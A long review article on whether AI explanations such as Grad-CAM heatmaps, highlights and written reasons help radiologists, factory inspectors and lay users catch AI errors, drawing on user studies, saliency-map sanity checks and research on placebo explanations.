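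The survey included a version with no explanation, and participants rated how understandable and practical it was. But the written results give no error rate for that version, so the figure of one half doesn't show that explanations caused the misplaced trust. The heatmap led to the most false diagnoses, which is apparently the opposite of what Kayser and colleagues found. However, each participant saw only one wrong diagnosis per format, so one unusually misleading X-ray could account for the difference.

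An explanation can also fail because people barely read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 online participants to predict which university students would drop out. They made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then chose again. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw the importance of each fact about the student as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a text. All three formats gave the same kind of information, so the study isolates the effect of format better than most.

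People took about 1.9 times as long over their second choice with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. They did not necessarily read everything in that time. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown it did not follow it. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. In general, people spent a little over half as long on their second choice when the AI agreed with them as when it did not.

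Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards, about the same as the AI's own 73%. Their second choices were right 75.1% of the time when made in under two seconds and 66.8% of the time when made in more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on the harder cases.

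## Studies in which heatmaps helped experts reject errors

In some experiments, professionals who saw heatmaps rejected the AI's errors more often than those who saw only its verdict. The strongest evidence comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, where workers checked photographs of printed circuit boards for missing, wrong or faulty components. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) describe this experiment and a matching one with radiologists in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*.

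### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

In both experiments, an AI gave each image a score from 0 to 100. The researchers told participants that a score below 90 meant the AI suspected a problem, and that the AI could be wrong. They randomly chose who saw only the score and who also saw a heatmap.

The 48 factory workers had an average of 13.8 years in the job. Each judged 200 boards, 28 of them defective, for 9,600 judgements in all. They had about ten seconds per board and, as in their normal work, a photograph of a faultless board for comparison. The 113 radiologists, who took part online, each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, for 5,650 judgements in all. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lesion.

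The two kinds of heatmap showed different things. The factory AI was trained on photographs of faultless boards, and its heatmap coloured the places where a new board differed from them. The radiologists saw ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's prediction.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
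|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and cut their median error rate to a fifth. Workers took about five seconds per board with or without heatmaps. Of the 26 workers with heatmaps, 19 did better than the AI did alone, which few participants in the studies described so far managed.

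The workers with heatmaps also caught more of the AI's mistakes, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). But a supplement to Senoner and colleagues' preprint shows that the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, flagging three good boards and passing two defective ones. The table's percentages therefore mean that workers without heatmaps accepted 15 of 110 wrong outputs, and workers with heatmaps accepted 4 of 130. The significance test compares workers, so it suggests that other workers would do similarly well on these five boards, but it can't show that heatmaps would expose other errors.

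Most of the workers' improvement came from boards on which the AI was right. Over 200 boards, the average worker wrongly overruled the AI on about 13 without heatmaps and about 3 with them. Heatmaps also helped workers catch AI errors, but only about 0.5 more per worker, because the AI made few errors and workers caught most of them without heatmaps.

The radiologists' balanced accuracy rose by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3) with heatmaps, but they did not get better at catching the AI's errors. They found the same share of lesions either way, so the whole gain came from healthy patients. The published figures imply that they correctly cleared about 77% of healthy X-rays with heatmaps and 68% without. They overruled the AI's wrong outputs less often with heatmaps, but the paper reports no significance test for that drop, which again rests on only five AI errors and could easily be chance.

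Heatmaps brought larger gains in Senoner and colleagues' study than the 1.5 points they added to a standard model in Jabbour and colleagues' study. Senoner and colleagues suggest this is because Jabbour's clinicians also saw a biased model, which may have lowered their trust in the AI. If so, heatmaps may bring large gains only until people see the AI make serious mistakes.

A factory worker can check many of the AI's alarms by comparing the highlighted part of a board with the same part of the reference photograph. If the two look identical, the alarm is probably false. A radiologist has no picture of the same lungs without a lesion, and highlighting a shadow doesn't show what it is. This could explain why heatmaps helped experts spot the AI's errors on circuit boards but not on X-rays. However, the factory AI was also much more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 95.6% against 82.2%,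 and the heatmaps were made with different methods.

### Five kinds of AI output in a chocolate factory

If highlights help because people can check the defect at a glance, they should also work well on other simple products. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested this with chocolate bars. They ran two laboratory experiments, each with 30 people from a university's volunteer pool. Participants had five seconds to look at a photograph of a mould holding 81 bars and decide whether any bar was faulty.

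Before each photograph, participants saw a simulated AI's verdict that the chocolate was faulty or fine. In half of the AI trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". The researchers placed the boxes by hand, which let them create each kind of AI mistake on purpose. The AI was fully right 70% of the time. The second experiment used only hairline fractures, the hardest fault to see.

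| What the AI did | Human errors in experiment 1, without and with the box | Human errors in experiment 2, without and with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Found a fault and marked it | 19.3% → 5.0% | 32.7% → 1.9% |
| Found a fault but marked the wrong bar | 17.2% → 27.4% | 29.3% → 54.1% |
| Missed a fault | 23.3% → 25.9% | 43.1% → 50.9% |
| Reported a fault in a good mould | 7.9% → 8.1% | 9.5% → 6.7% |
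| Correctly passed a good mould | 1.9% → 1.1% | 2.8% → 2.2% |

Only the changes in the top two rows were statistically significant. In the second experiment, boxes cut the overall error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% because the AI usually marked real faults correctly, but this overall rate does not show the harm done by misplaced boxes.

False alarms should be the easiest mistakes to catch with a box, since anyone can see that the marked bar is intact. People rejected them faster with a box, by half a second in the first experiment and one second in the second. Their accuracy did not detectably improve, because an easy check can improve accuracy only where people would otherwise have believed the AI, and they already rejected more than 90% of false alarms without a box.

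Misplaced boxes unexpectedly led many people to reject correct verdicts of "faulty". They looked at the intact bar the box marked, saw nothing wrong with it and passed the whole mould. In the second experiment, eye tracking showed that these boxes cut the time people spent searching the rest of the mould from 2.6 seconds to 1.6, and the share of trials in which they looked at the real fault from 75% to 54%.

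These participants checked the AI's reason, correctly found that it was bad, and then rejected a verdict that happened to be right. In a conference abstract, *How does correct and incorrect explainable artificial intelligence affect visual search?*, the same team concludes that people sometimes check the AI's specific suggestion but don't properly consider alternatives. A display can be easy to check and still cause errors if people treat a bad reason as proof of a wrong answer.

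Müller and colleagues also describe older research on marks in medical images that supports the same conclusion. Readers of tumour images found more tumours inside a complete circle than inside a dashed one, but fewer outside the complete circle. In a mammography study, marks on healthy tissue led readers to clear patients whose cancer was visible elsewhere in the image.

When the AI misses a fault, it marks nothing, so the boxes could not help with those moulds. People made slightly more errors in the blocks with boxes, though that may be chance. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, low scores likewise came without a heatmap.

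The Siemens workers, however, saw a heatmap for every board, including boards with high scores, so a defective component could show up in colour even when the AI had passed the board. The AI missed two defects, giving the 26 workers with heatmaps 52 chances to be misled. They accepted only four wrong outputs of any kind, so they must have caught at least 48 of the 52. By comparison, Taib and colleagues' mammogram readers found only 39% of the cancers that their AI had missed. A misplaced component is far easier to see than an early cancer, so the displays can't explain the whole difference.

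### Mammograms with altered ratings

One experiment also found a large benefit from heatmaps for mammograms, even though mammograms are hard to check at a glance. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026), six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI's suggested BI-RADS category, and finally with the category and a Grad-CAM heatmap.

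According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category to create errors that were plausible rather than obvious. When the AI's advice appeared before the radiologist's own decision, they counted how often radiologists followed a wrong rating (automation bias). When it appeared afterward, they counted how often radiologists changed a correct rating to match a wrong one.

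| | AI rating only | AI rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong rating shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct rating to match a wrong one | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps appear to have halved both kinds of mistake. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for other factors, gives a smaller effect on automation bias, an odds ratio of 0.56 (0.44 to 0.71). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On that estimate, heatmaps reduced the rate of automation bias from 36.1% to about 24%, or by roughly a third.

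The order of the readings is a serious weakness because the heatmaps always came last. The team left at least a month between readings to limit memory effects, but by the final round each radiologist had already read every mammogram twice. They had also completed a round with an AI that was often off by one category, so some may have learned to doubt it. A fair comparison would have given half the radiologists the heatmaps in the second round and removed them in the third. The four radiologists in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* also began by reading all 200 images unaided, which raises a similar concern.

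Practice does not always produce such a gain. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists also saw explanations in the last of three rounds, but they caught no more of the AI's errors than before.

The planted errors are a further problem because the heatmaps may not have matched them. If the model rates a lump as suspicious and the researchers change the displayed rating to "probably benign" without recalculating the heatmap, the heatmap still reflects the model's original, correct judgement. AuntMinnieEurope describes changes to the ratings but none to the heatmaps. In ordinary use, a mistaken rating and its heatmap come from the same mistaken calculation, so the heatmap would be less likely to contradict the error.

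How much this matters depends on whether the heatmaps' colours could reveal an error of one category. If they could not, it is hard to see how the heatmaps helped radiologists reject these errors, and practice is a more likely explanation.

Most wrong ratings in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment were also off by one category, but the experiment found no such protection. Its groups were small, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but it was less likely to miss a halving of errors. Its result is the more reliable of the two because it used random assignment and had many more readers, even though a radiologist drew its heatmaps by hand.

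Pesapane and colleagues acknowledge that their AI erred far more often than a real product would and that half the mammograms showed cancer. They present the study as a demonstration that bias can be reduced, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in screening.

### Help with sleep recordings, before or after scoring

Showing the radiologists the AI's advice only after they had made their own ratings did little to protect them from its errors. Without heatmaps, they abandoned their own correct ratings about as often (33.9%) as they followed wrong AI ratings shown first (36.1%). In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested whether timing matters more when the AI also provides explanations.

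Eight professionals marked arousals in overnight recordings of brain waves and other body signals. Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose sleep disorders. The professionals worked alone, with an AI that only marked events, or with a transparent AI that also showed its confidence, the threshold it used to decide, and the signals that had counted most in the minute around each event. They had the AI's help either from the start or afterwards, as a check on their own marks.

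When participants used the AI as a later check, the transparent version improved the median score for locating arousals by about 30% compared with the opaque one. Checking afterwards also made the total count of arousals more accurate. Both transparency and later checking took extra time, and most participants preferred to have help from the start. As with Kayser and colleagues' written explanations, the option people preferred did not bring the best results.

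A plausible reason the heatmaps helped is that the experts had their own answers to compare with the AI's. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, showing people the model's formula was no longer harmful when they priced the flats themselves first. But the radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' study also had their own answers, and a third of the time they gave up a correct one. Making a judgement first may help only if the display gives people a way to check which answer is right.

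The kind of error probably helped as well. Kraft and colleagues set the AI's threshold using the F2 score:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

Here P is the share of the AI's marked events that are real, and R is the share of real events that it marks. An AI with P = 0.5 and R = 0.9 scores 0.78, while one with P = 0.9 and R = 0.5 scores 0.55. The score therefore favours an AI that marks too many events over one that misses some. The team chose it because clinicians can remove false alarms but have nothing to inspect when the AI misses an event.

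The study does not isolate the effect of the explanations. The transparent version added confidence levels and a threshold as well as the important signals, and any of these could have helped. The scores also combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. The team found that people with AI beat people without it, but it measured both groups against the clinical standard used to train the AI, so a scorer who copied the AI would have moved closer to that standard.

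### How much skill the reader needs

Less skilled users seem to gain more from heatmaps, if they know enough to check them. In Pesapane and colleagues' study, the two least experienced radiologists' rate of automation bias fell from 41.7% to 20.0% with heatmaps. The rate for the two most experienced fell from 30.0% to about one in six altered cases. With two people in each group, one unusual radiologist could account for the difference.

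Kraft and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but did not significantly help experienced ones. However, Senoner and colleagues point out that the explanations in that experiment were annotations by human experts, so it can't show what a real model's heatmaps would do. In an older mammography study that Müller and colleagues describe, computer marks improved weaker readers' performance and worsened stronger readers' performance.

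Expertise made little difference to how much heatmaps helped in the circuit-board task. When Senoner and colleagues repeated it with online workers who had no background in it, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory's professionals. Anyone can compare a component that the heatmap has coloured with a photograph of a good one. The lay people who judged moles in the experiment that Zewe describes had no such reference, and they improved largely by deferring to the AI.

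## What a heatmap can and cannot reveal about an error

Unlike the circuit-board workers, a doctor has no reference photograph, only the scan and the heatmap. The heatmap alone can reveal a wrong diagnosis only if it looks different from the heatmap for a correct one. If the two look alike, more training or care won't help, because the heatmap doesn't contain the information the doctor needs to tell them apart.

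### How software computes a heatmap

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the class activation map, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. Both methods start from the small grids the network produces, one for each learned pattern. DenseNet-121, a common network in chest X-ray research, turns a 320-by-320-pixel X-ray into 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 squares.

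The network then averages each grid, multiplies each average by a learned weight, and adds up the results and a constant:

score = w₁ × mean(A₁) + w₂ × mean(A₂) + … + b

Here A₁ is the first grid, w₁ is its weight for the disease in question, and b is the constant. A pattern with a positive weight counts towards the disease and one with a negative weight counts against it. To make the map M, software applies the same weights to the grids without averaging them first:

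M = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

Suppose a network has only two patterns and grids of two by two squares. The first grid is (3, 1, 0, 0), with a weight of 2, and the second is (0, 2, 0, 2), with a weight of −1. The map is then (6, 0, 0, −2). Both grids average 1, so the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, plus the constant. The map also averages 1. The two numbers always match, because weighting the averages gives the same result as averaging the weighted grids:

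score = Σ wₖ × mean(Aₖ) + b = mean(Σ wₖAₖ) + b = mean(M) + b

For any network that averages its last layer, the score is the mean of the map plus a constant. Zhou and colleagues left the constant out of their version because it made almost no difference to accuracy.

Two X-rays could have the maps (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). The first has a single bright spot and the second an even glow, but the network gives them the same score because both average 1. It would also give that score to (0, 0, 0, 4), where the bright spot could be on the shoulder instead of the lung. The score depends only on the total amount of evidence, not on where the map shows it. A heatmap can therefore add information beyond the score only if the evidence for wrong answers tends to lie in different places from the evidence for right ones.

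The coloured overlay leaves out some of the information in the underlying map. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) describes the standard practice of setting negative values to zero and rescaling the rest to run from 0 to 1. The maps (4, 0, 0, 0), (0.4, 0, 0, 0) and (4, −4, 0, 0) then all produce the same picture, although their averages are 1, 0.1 and 0. A doctor therefore can't tell from the brightness whether the evidence was strong, or see the evidence against the diagnosis.

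### From class activation maps to Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to the many networks that don't average their last layer. The software runs the image through the network and keeps the grids. For every square of every grid, it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score for the chosen disease would rise if the value in that square rose slightly. It averages the gradients over each grid to get one weight per grid, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero.

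In a network that averages its last layer, the gradient in every square of a grid is wₖ divided by the number of squares. Grad-CAM then gives the class activation map without its negative values. The remaining values are scaled down, but this doesn't change the picture.

In other networks, averaging the gradients can put colour in the wrong place. Suppose a grid is (2, 2, 0, 0) and the network's weights for the squares are (3, −1, 0, 0). The first square adds 6 to the score and the second subtracts 2. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 0.5 and produces (1, 1, 0, 0), which colours both squares equally even though the second lowered the score. Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each square by its own weight and produces (6, −2, 0, 0). They prove that in networks with a single final layer after the grids, HiResCAM marks only places that raised the score. If Grad-CAM colours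 the shoulder in such a network, the heatmap method may be at fault and the diagnosis may be sound.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well Grad-CAM reflects the model by covering patches of 2,510 images and recording how the model's score changed. Patches that changed the score tended to be the ones Grad-CAM had coloured, but the correlation was only 0.254. This was higher than for most of the methods they compared it with, whose correlations ranged from 0.168 to 0.220.

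### Doctors, nurses and random networks

Selvaraju and colleagues also used heatmaps to find a real fault. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 photographs of each from an image search. It did well on other photographs from the search, but its accuracy on a separate test was 82%. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team put more male nurses and female doctors into the training set, and accuracy rose to 90%.

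Conditions here were favourable because the researchers knew that the network had done badly, they could look at many heatmaps, and anyone can see that a hairstyle is a poor reason to call someone a nurse. When the team looked at individual images that another network had misclassified, they found that the heatmap often made the mistake "seem justifiable". Selvaraju and colleagues present this as insight into why networks fail. It may be that for a researcher who knows the right answer, but it gives a user who doesn't know it a plausible reason to accept the wrong one.

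Two years later, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Neither network has learned anything useful about what the images show. If either network's heatmaps look the same as a properly trained network's, they can't be explaining what the trained network learned.

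Grad-CAM heatmaps changed in both tests, as did the simplest heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its gradient. But Guided Backpropagation, which traces only positive influences back to the pixels, gave nearly the same picture even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM to get sharper images. The results resembled those of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a model. With two other methods, the random weights scrambled the plus and minus signs, but the outline of a bird remained visible. Anyone checking by eye would probably have thought that outline was a sensible reason to answer "bird". Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023).

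Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 online workers to compare two networks by their heatmaps, using images that both networks got right. The workers rated the more accurate network as more reliable, by 1.27 points on a scale from −2 to 2 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Both methods later failed the randomisation tests, which casts doubt on this result. The two networks had different designs, and heatmaps of this sort can still depend on a network's design, so the workers may have responded to the designs rather than to what the networks had learned.

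Later work suggests that failing a test is weaker evidence against a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the pictures showed two objects and only one determined the label. Researchers still use the tests as a minimum requirement. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says any explanation method should pass them, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer test to a new kind of heatmap.

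However, readers can learn little about a model's errors from whether its heatmaps pass. The heatmaps from Jabbour and colleagues' age model would probably pass too, because they marked bone as a result of what the model had learned, but they would still appear next to a wrong pneumonia score.

### Right and wrong answers at three sites

In the preprint *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested directly whether heatmaps differ between right and wrong answers. They trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer type of network without the averaging step, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then ran both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi.

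For each X-ray, the networks decided whether each of up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, was present. Each network made 303,768 of these decisions. According to the labels, between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were absent, so there were plenty of errors to detect.

The team first checked whether the hottest point of each heatmap fell inside the area radiologists had outlined. Across 520 findings at Stanford, it did so 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. When other radiologists were asked to mark the most representative point, their marks fell inside the area 88.8% of the time. The outlines came from a 2022 study of seven heatmap methods. According to Harvard Medical School, those methods also located findings less well than human experts did.

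The heatmaps' accuracy varied widely by finding. DenseNet-121's heatmaps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts at NIH but only 5.3% of thickened lung linings in Hanoi. The 520 findings include some that the network missed, where a poor heatmap is less surprising. When DenseNet-121 correctly reported a finding at Stanford, its heatmap hit the right area 68.7% of the time, so a doctor who rejected every diagnosis with a misplaced hottest point would have rejected about three in ten of these correct diagnoses. The chocolate inspectors in Müller and colleagues' experiments made the same kind of mistake when a box marked the wrong bar.

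A hit rate can't show whether heatmaps expose false alarms, because a finding that isn't there has no correct location. Chapagai and colleagues therefore measured how far each heatmap was concentrated on the chest, which they call anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

If the chest region covers half the image and contains 80% of the heat, enrichment is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Heat spread evenly over the whole image gives 1. For DenseNet-121, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether the reports were right or wrong. Fewer than 3% of its reports had an enrichment below 1, so obviously misplaced heatmaps were rare even though more than four in ten reports were wrong.

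The team used a failure-detection AUROC to measure how well enrichment separated correct decisions from wrong ones. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The table compares enrichment with the network's confidence, measured by how far its score was from the cut-off for reporting a finding.

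| Reported findings | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet-121, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Transformer, enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Transformer, confidence | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |

Enrichment was close to useless in five of the six cases. Confidence was a better guide in all six, but still only a modest one.

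The heatmap could still have been useful if it caught errors that the network's confidence missed. The team built an error detector from that confidence and the stability of the network's answer when the X-ray was mirrored. They calibrated one version with enrichment and one without on half of the NIH patients, then compared the two on all the other patients. For reported findings, the largest gain from adding enrichment was 0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

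Adding enrichment lowered the AUROC of DenseNet-121's error detector in Hanoi from 0.669 to 0.646. Among NIH reports made with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed, so a hospital there that installed this check after testing it on NIH patients would have been misled by concentrated heatmaps.

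Two other explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, showed the same reversal, so the cause can't be a quirk of Grad-CAM. (LIME hides different pieces of an image and measures how the score changes.) The transformer did not show the reversal.

Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from the mix of findings at each site. Enlarged hearts made up 3% of DenseNet-121's reports at NIH and 15% in Hanoi, and their heatmaps were the most concentrated of the ten findings compared. If the network was usually right about enlarged hearts in Hanoi, concentrated heatmaps would be associated with correct reports overall, even if they couldn't distinguish correct reports of enlarged hearts from incorrect ones. The results for individual findings fit this account, with a median AUROC for enrichment among reports of the same finding of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

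### Why the wrong answers looked right

The class-score identity helps explain these results. A network reports a disease with confidence when the map has a high average, which requires strong evidence somewhere in the image. A shadow that the network mistakes for pneumonia provides that evidence, and it lies in the lung, just as real pneumonia would. Heatmaps could in principle still reveal errors if the location of the highlighted area distinguished correct predictions from errors, but in these data it mostly did not.

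The area a heatmap highlights can't reveal some errors. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked most Stanford patients with edema above those without it, so the main fault was a cut-off that didn't suit the new hospital. Moving the cut-off would change the diagnosis but not the heatmap.

Heatmaps were more informative about missed findings. When DenseNet-121 reported nothing, its heatmap was usually more concentrated on the chest for a finding that was present than for one that was absent. In Hanoi, this was true of about 78% of such pairs. In these cases, the network had detected evidence of the finding, but not enough to reach the cut-off.

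A detector calibrated at NIH gained almost nothing from this, because the network's confidence already identified most near misses. After the team recalibrated it with labelled cases from Stanford, enrichment raised the AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. Using this information in practice would require local labelled cases and a heatmap for every finding the network rejects. Recalibration did not detectably improve results at any site for findings the networks did report.

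### What a chest-wide score leaves out

Chapagai and colleagues tested numbers computed from heatmaps, not people looking at them. They defined the chest region as a slightly enlarged outline around the lungs and heart, which also includes much of the spine and ribs. A heatmap centred on the spine would therefore score well, although a radiologist might find it absurd as evidence of pneumonia. People can also judge whether the highlighted shadow looks like disease, which no measure of how concentrated the heat is can capture. The study gives strong evidence that checking whether the heat is on the chest doesn't catch errors, but weaker evidence about whether closer inspection by an expert would.

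The NIH labels are another weakness, because software extracted them from radiology reports and some are wrong. Some of the "false alarms" in the NIH data were probably real findings, which would make the heatmaps for correct and incorrect predictions look more alike than they are. But panels of radiologists produced the Stanford and Hanoi labels, and at Stanford enrichment was still no better than chance.

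Chapagai and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. Zain and colleagues (2026) used only the Hanoi X-rays and concluded that a heatmap's overlap with a radiologist's outline is not evidence that the diagnosis is correct. The other study combined explanation quality with the model's confidence within a single dataset and found marginal gains.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A heatmap that can't reveal an individual error might still reveal that the model relies on the wrong cues, as the doctor and nurse heatmaps did. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works when users don't know what to look for. They imagined an engineer given an arthritis-detection model that relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

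The team planted such cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, used to estimate bone age, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a child before puberty. Other models learned from images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. To test whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other categories. They counted the model as faulty if it then moved more than 85% of those images into the category linked to the cue, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

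They used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare heatmaps, treating scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They tested four methods that colour individual pixels, but not Grad-CAM. On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. Someone who already suspected that the model relied on the tag could therefore have used the heatmaps to confirm it.

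But the sound model's heatmaps also resembled that ideal, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61, although the model did not rely on the tag. A coloured tag is therefore weak evidence that a model depends on it, and an engineer who rejected every model whose heatmap coloured the tag would reject sound ones too. No method reliably showed that a model relied on the blurred background.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may see only images without it, so the team compared the faulty and sound models' heatmaps on ordinary images. For hand X-rays, similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods. On the team's scale, scores that low mean the two models' heatmaps look visibly different. That difference would help an engineer who had both models and knew which was sound, but the engineer in this scenario has only one model.

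The paper also describes an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how strongly they would recommend using a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on irrelevant cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
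|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Test of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that unwarned users did not clearly reject the faulty model, whichever type of explanation they saw. Only warned users who were given the concept test did. That test measures how much a model depends on a concept such as "stripes", but someone has to think of the concept first.

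The ratings are slightly more favorable to heatmaps than this conclusion. Among people shown heatmaps, the median rating was one point lower for the faulty model than for the sound one, with or without a warning. People given no explanation did not rate the faulty model lower. Heatmaps may therefore have raised some doubt, but the faulty model's median rating of 3 is neutral and would be unlikely to stop anyone from using it.

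*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some may reveal it effectively. A good score would show that an explanation contains information about the cue, but an engineer might still not notice it.

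## Why a plausible explanation raises trust

Chapagai and colleagues' heatmaps looked much the same whether the network was right or wrong. Explanations that reveal so little about errors give people no good reason to trust an AI more, yet some explanations have raised trust. In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatologists trusted the AI slightly more when they could see its reasons. In Kayser and colleagues' study, readers gave written explanations their highest trust ratings.

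Information overload may explain why people miss mistakes, but not why they would trust the AI more. Seeing their own reasons repeated may have reassured the dermatologists, but only a little. Psychologists have proposed several other causes, many based on experiments that didn't involve AI, and more than one could contribute.

### Any reason may be better than none

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether people listen to reasons. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard "because I'm in a rush", and the rest also heard "because I have to make copies", which is not a real reason, since everyone at a copying machine has to make copies. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter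 had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

| Share who agreed | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% | 24% |
| Empty reason | 93% | 24% |
| Real reason | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small. Langer and colleagues think people were following a habit, roughly "a favour plus a reason means yes", without taking in what the reason was. Someone who sees a heatmap next to a diagnosis might likewise notice that the AI has given a reason but not examine it.

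But the empty reason did not make people more likely to agree to a large favour. People seem to listen to the reason when more is asked of them, and accepting a diagnosis is more like a large favour than a small one. The famous result for small favours also rests on a difference of only five people, since 9 of 15 agreed without a reason and 14 of 15 agreed with the empty one. In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), people's willingness to give up their place depended on the kind of reason they heard, which suggests that they were listening.

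Professionals may be susceptible too. Langer and colleagues also posted a pointless five-question survey to 40 doctors and 40 people from the telephone directory. Some covering letters had a form the researchers thought familiar, such as a signed request, and others had an odd form, such as a signed demand. Doctors returned 55% of the surveys with familiar letters and 32% of the others. The general public returned 20% and 37%, respectively. The researchers suggest that the doctors had seen more letters in the familiar form and responded to it out of habit. If so, a radiologist who sees heatmaps every day could become less attentive to them, though the doctors' mistake of returning a pointless survey was harmless.

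*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested software explanations that gave no real reason. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

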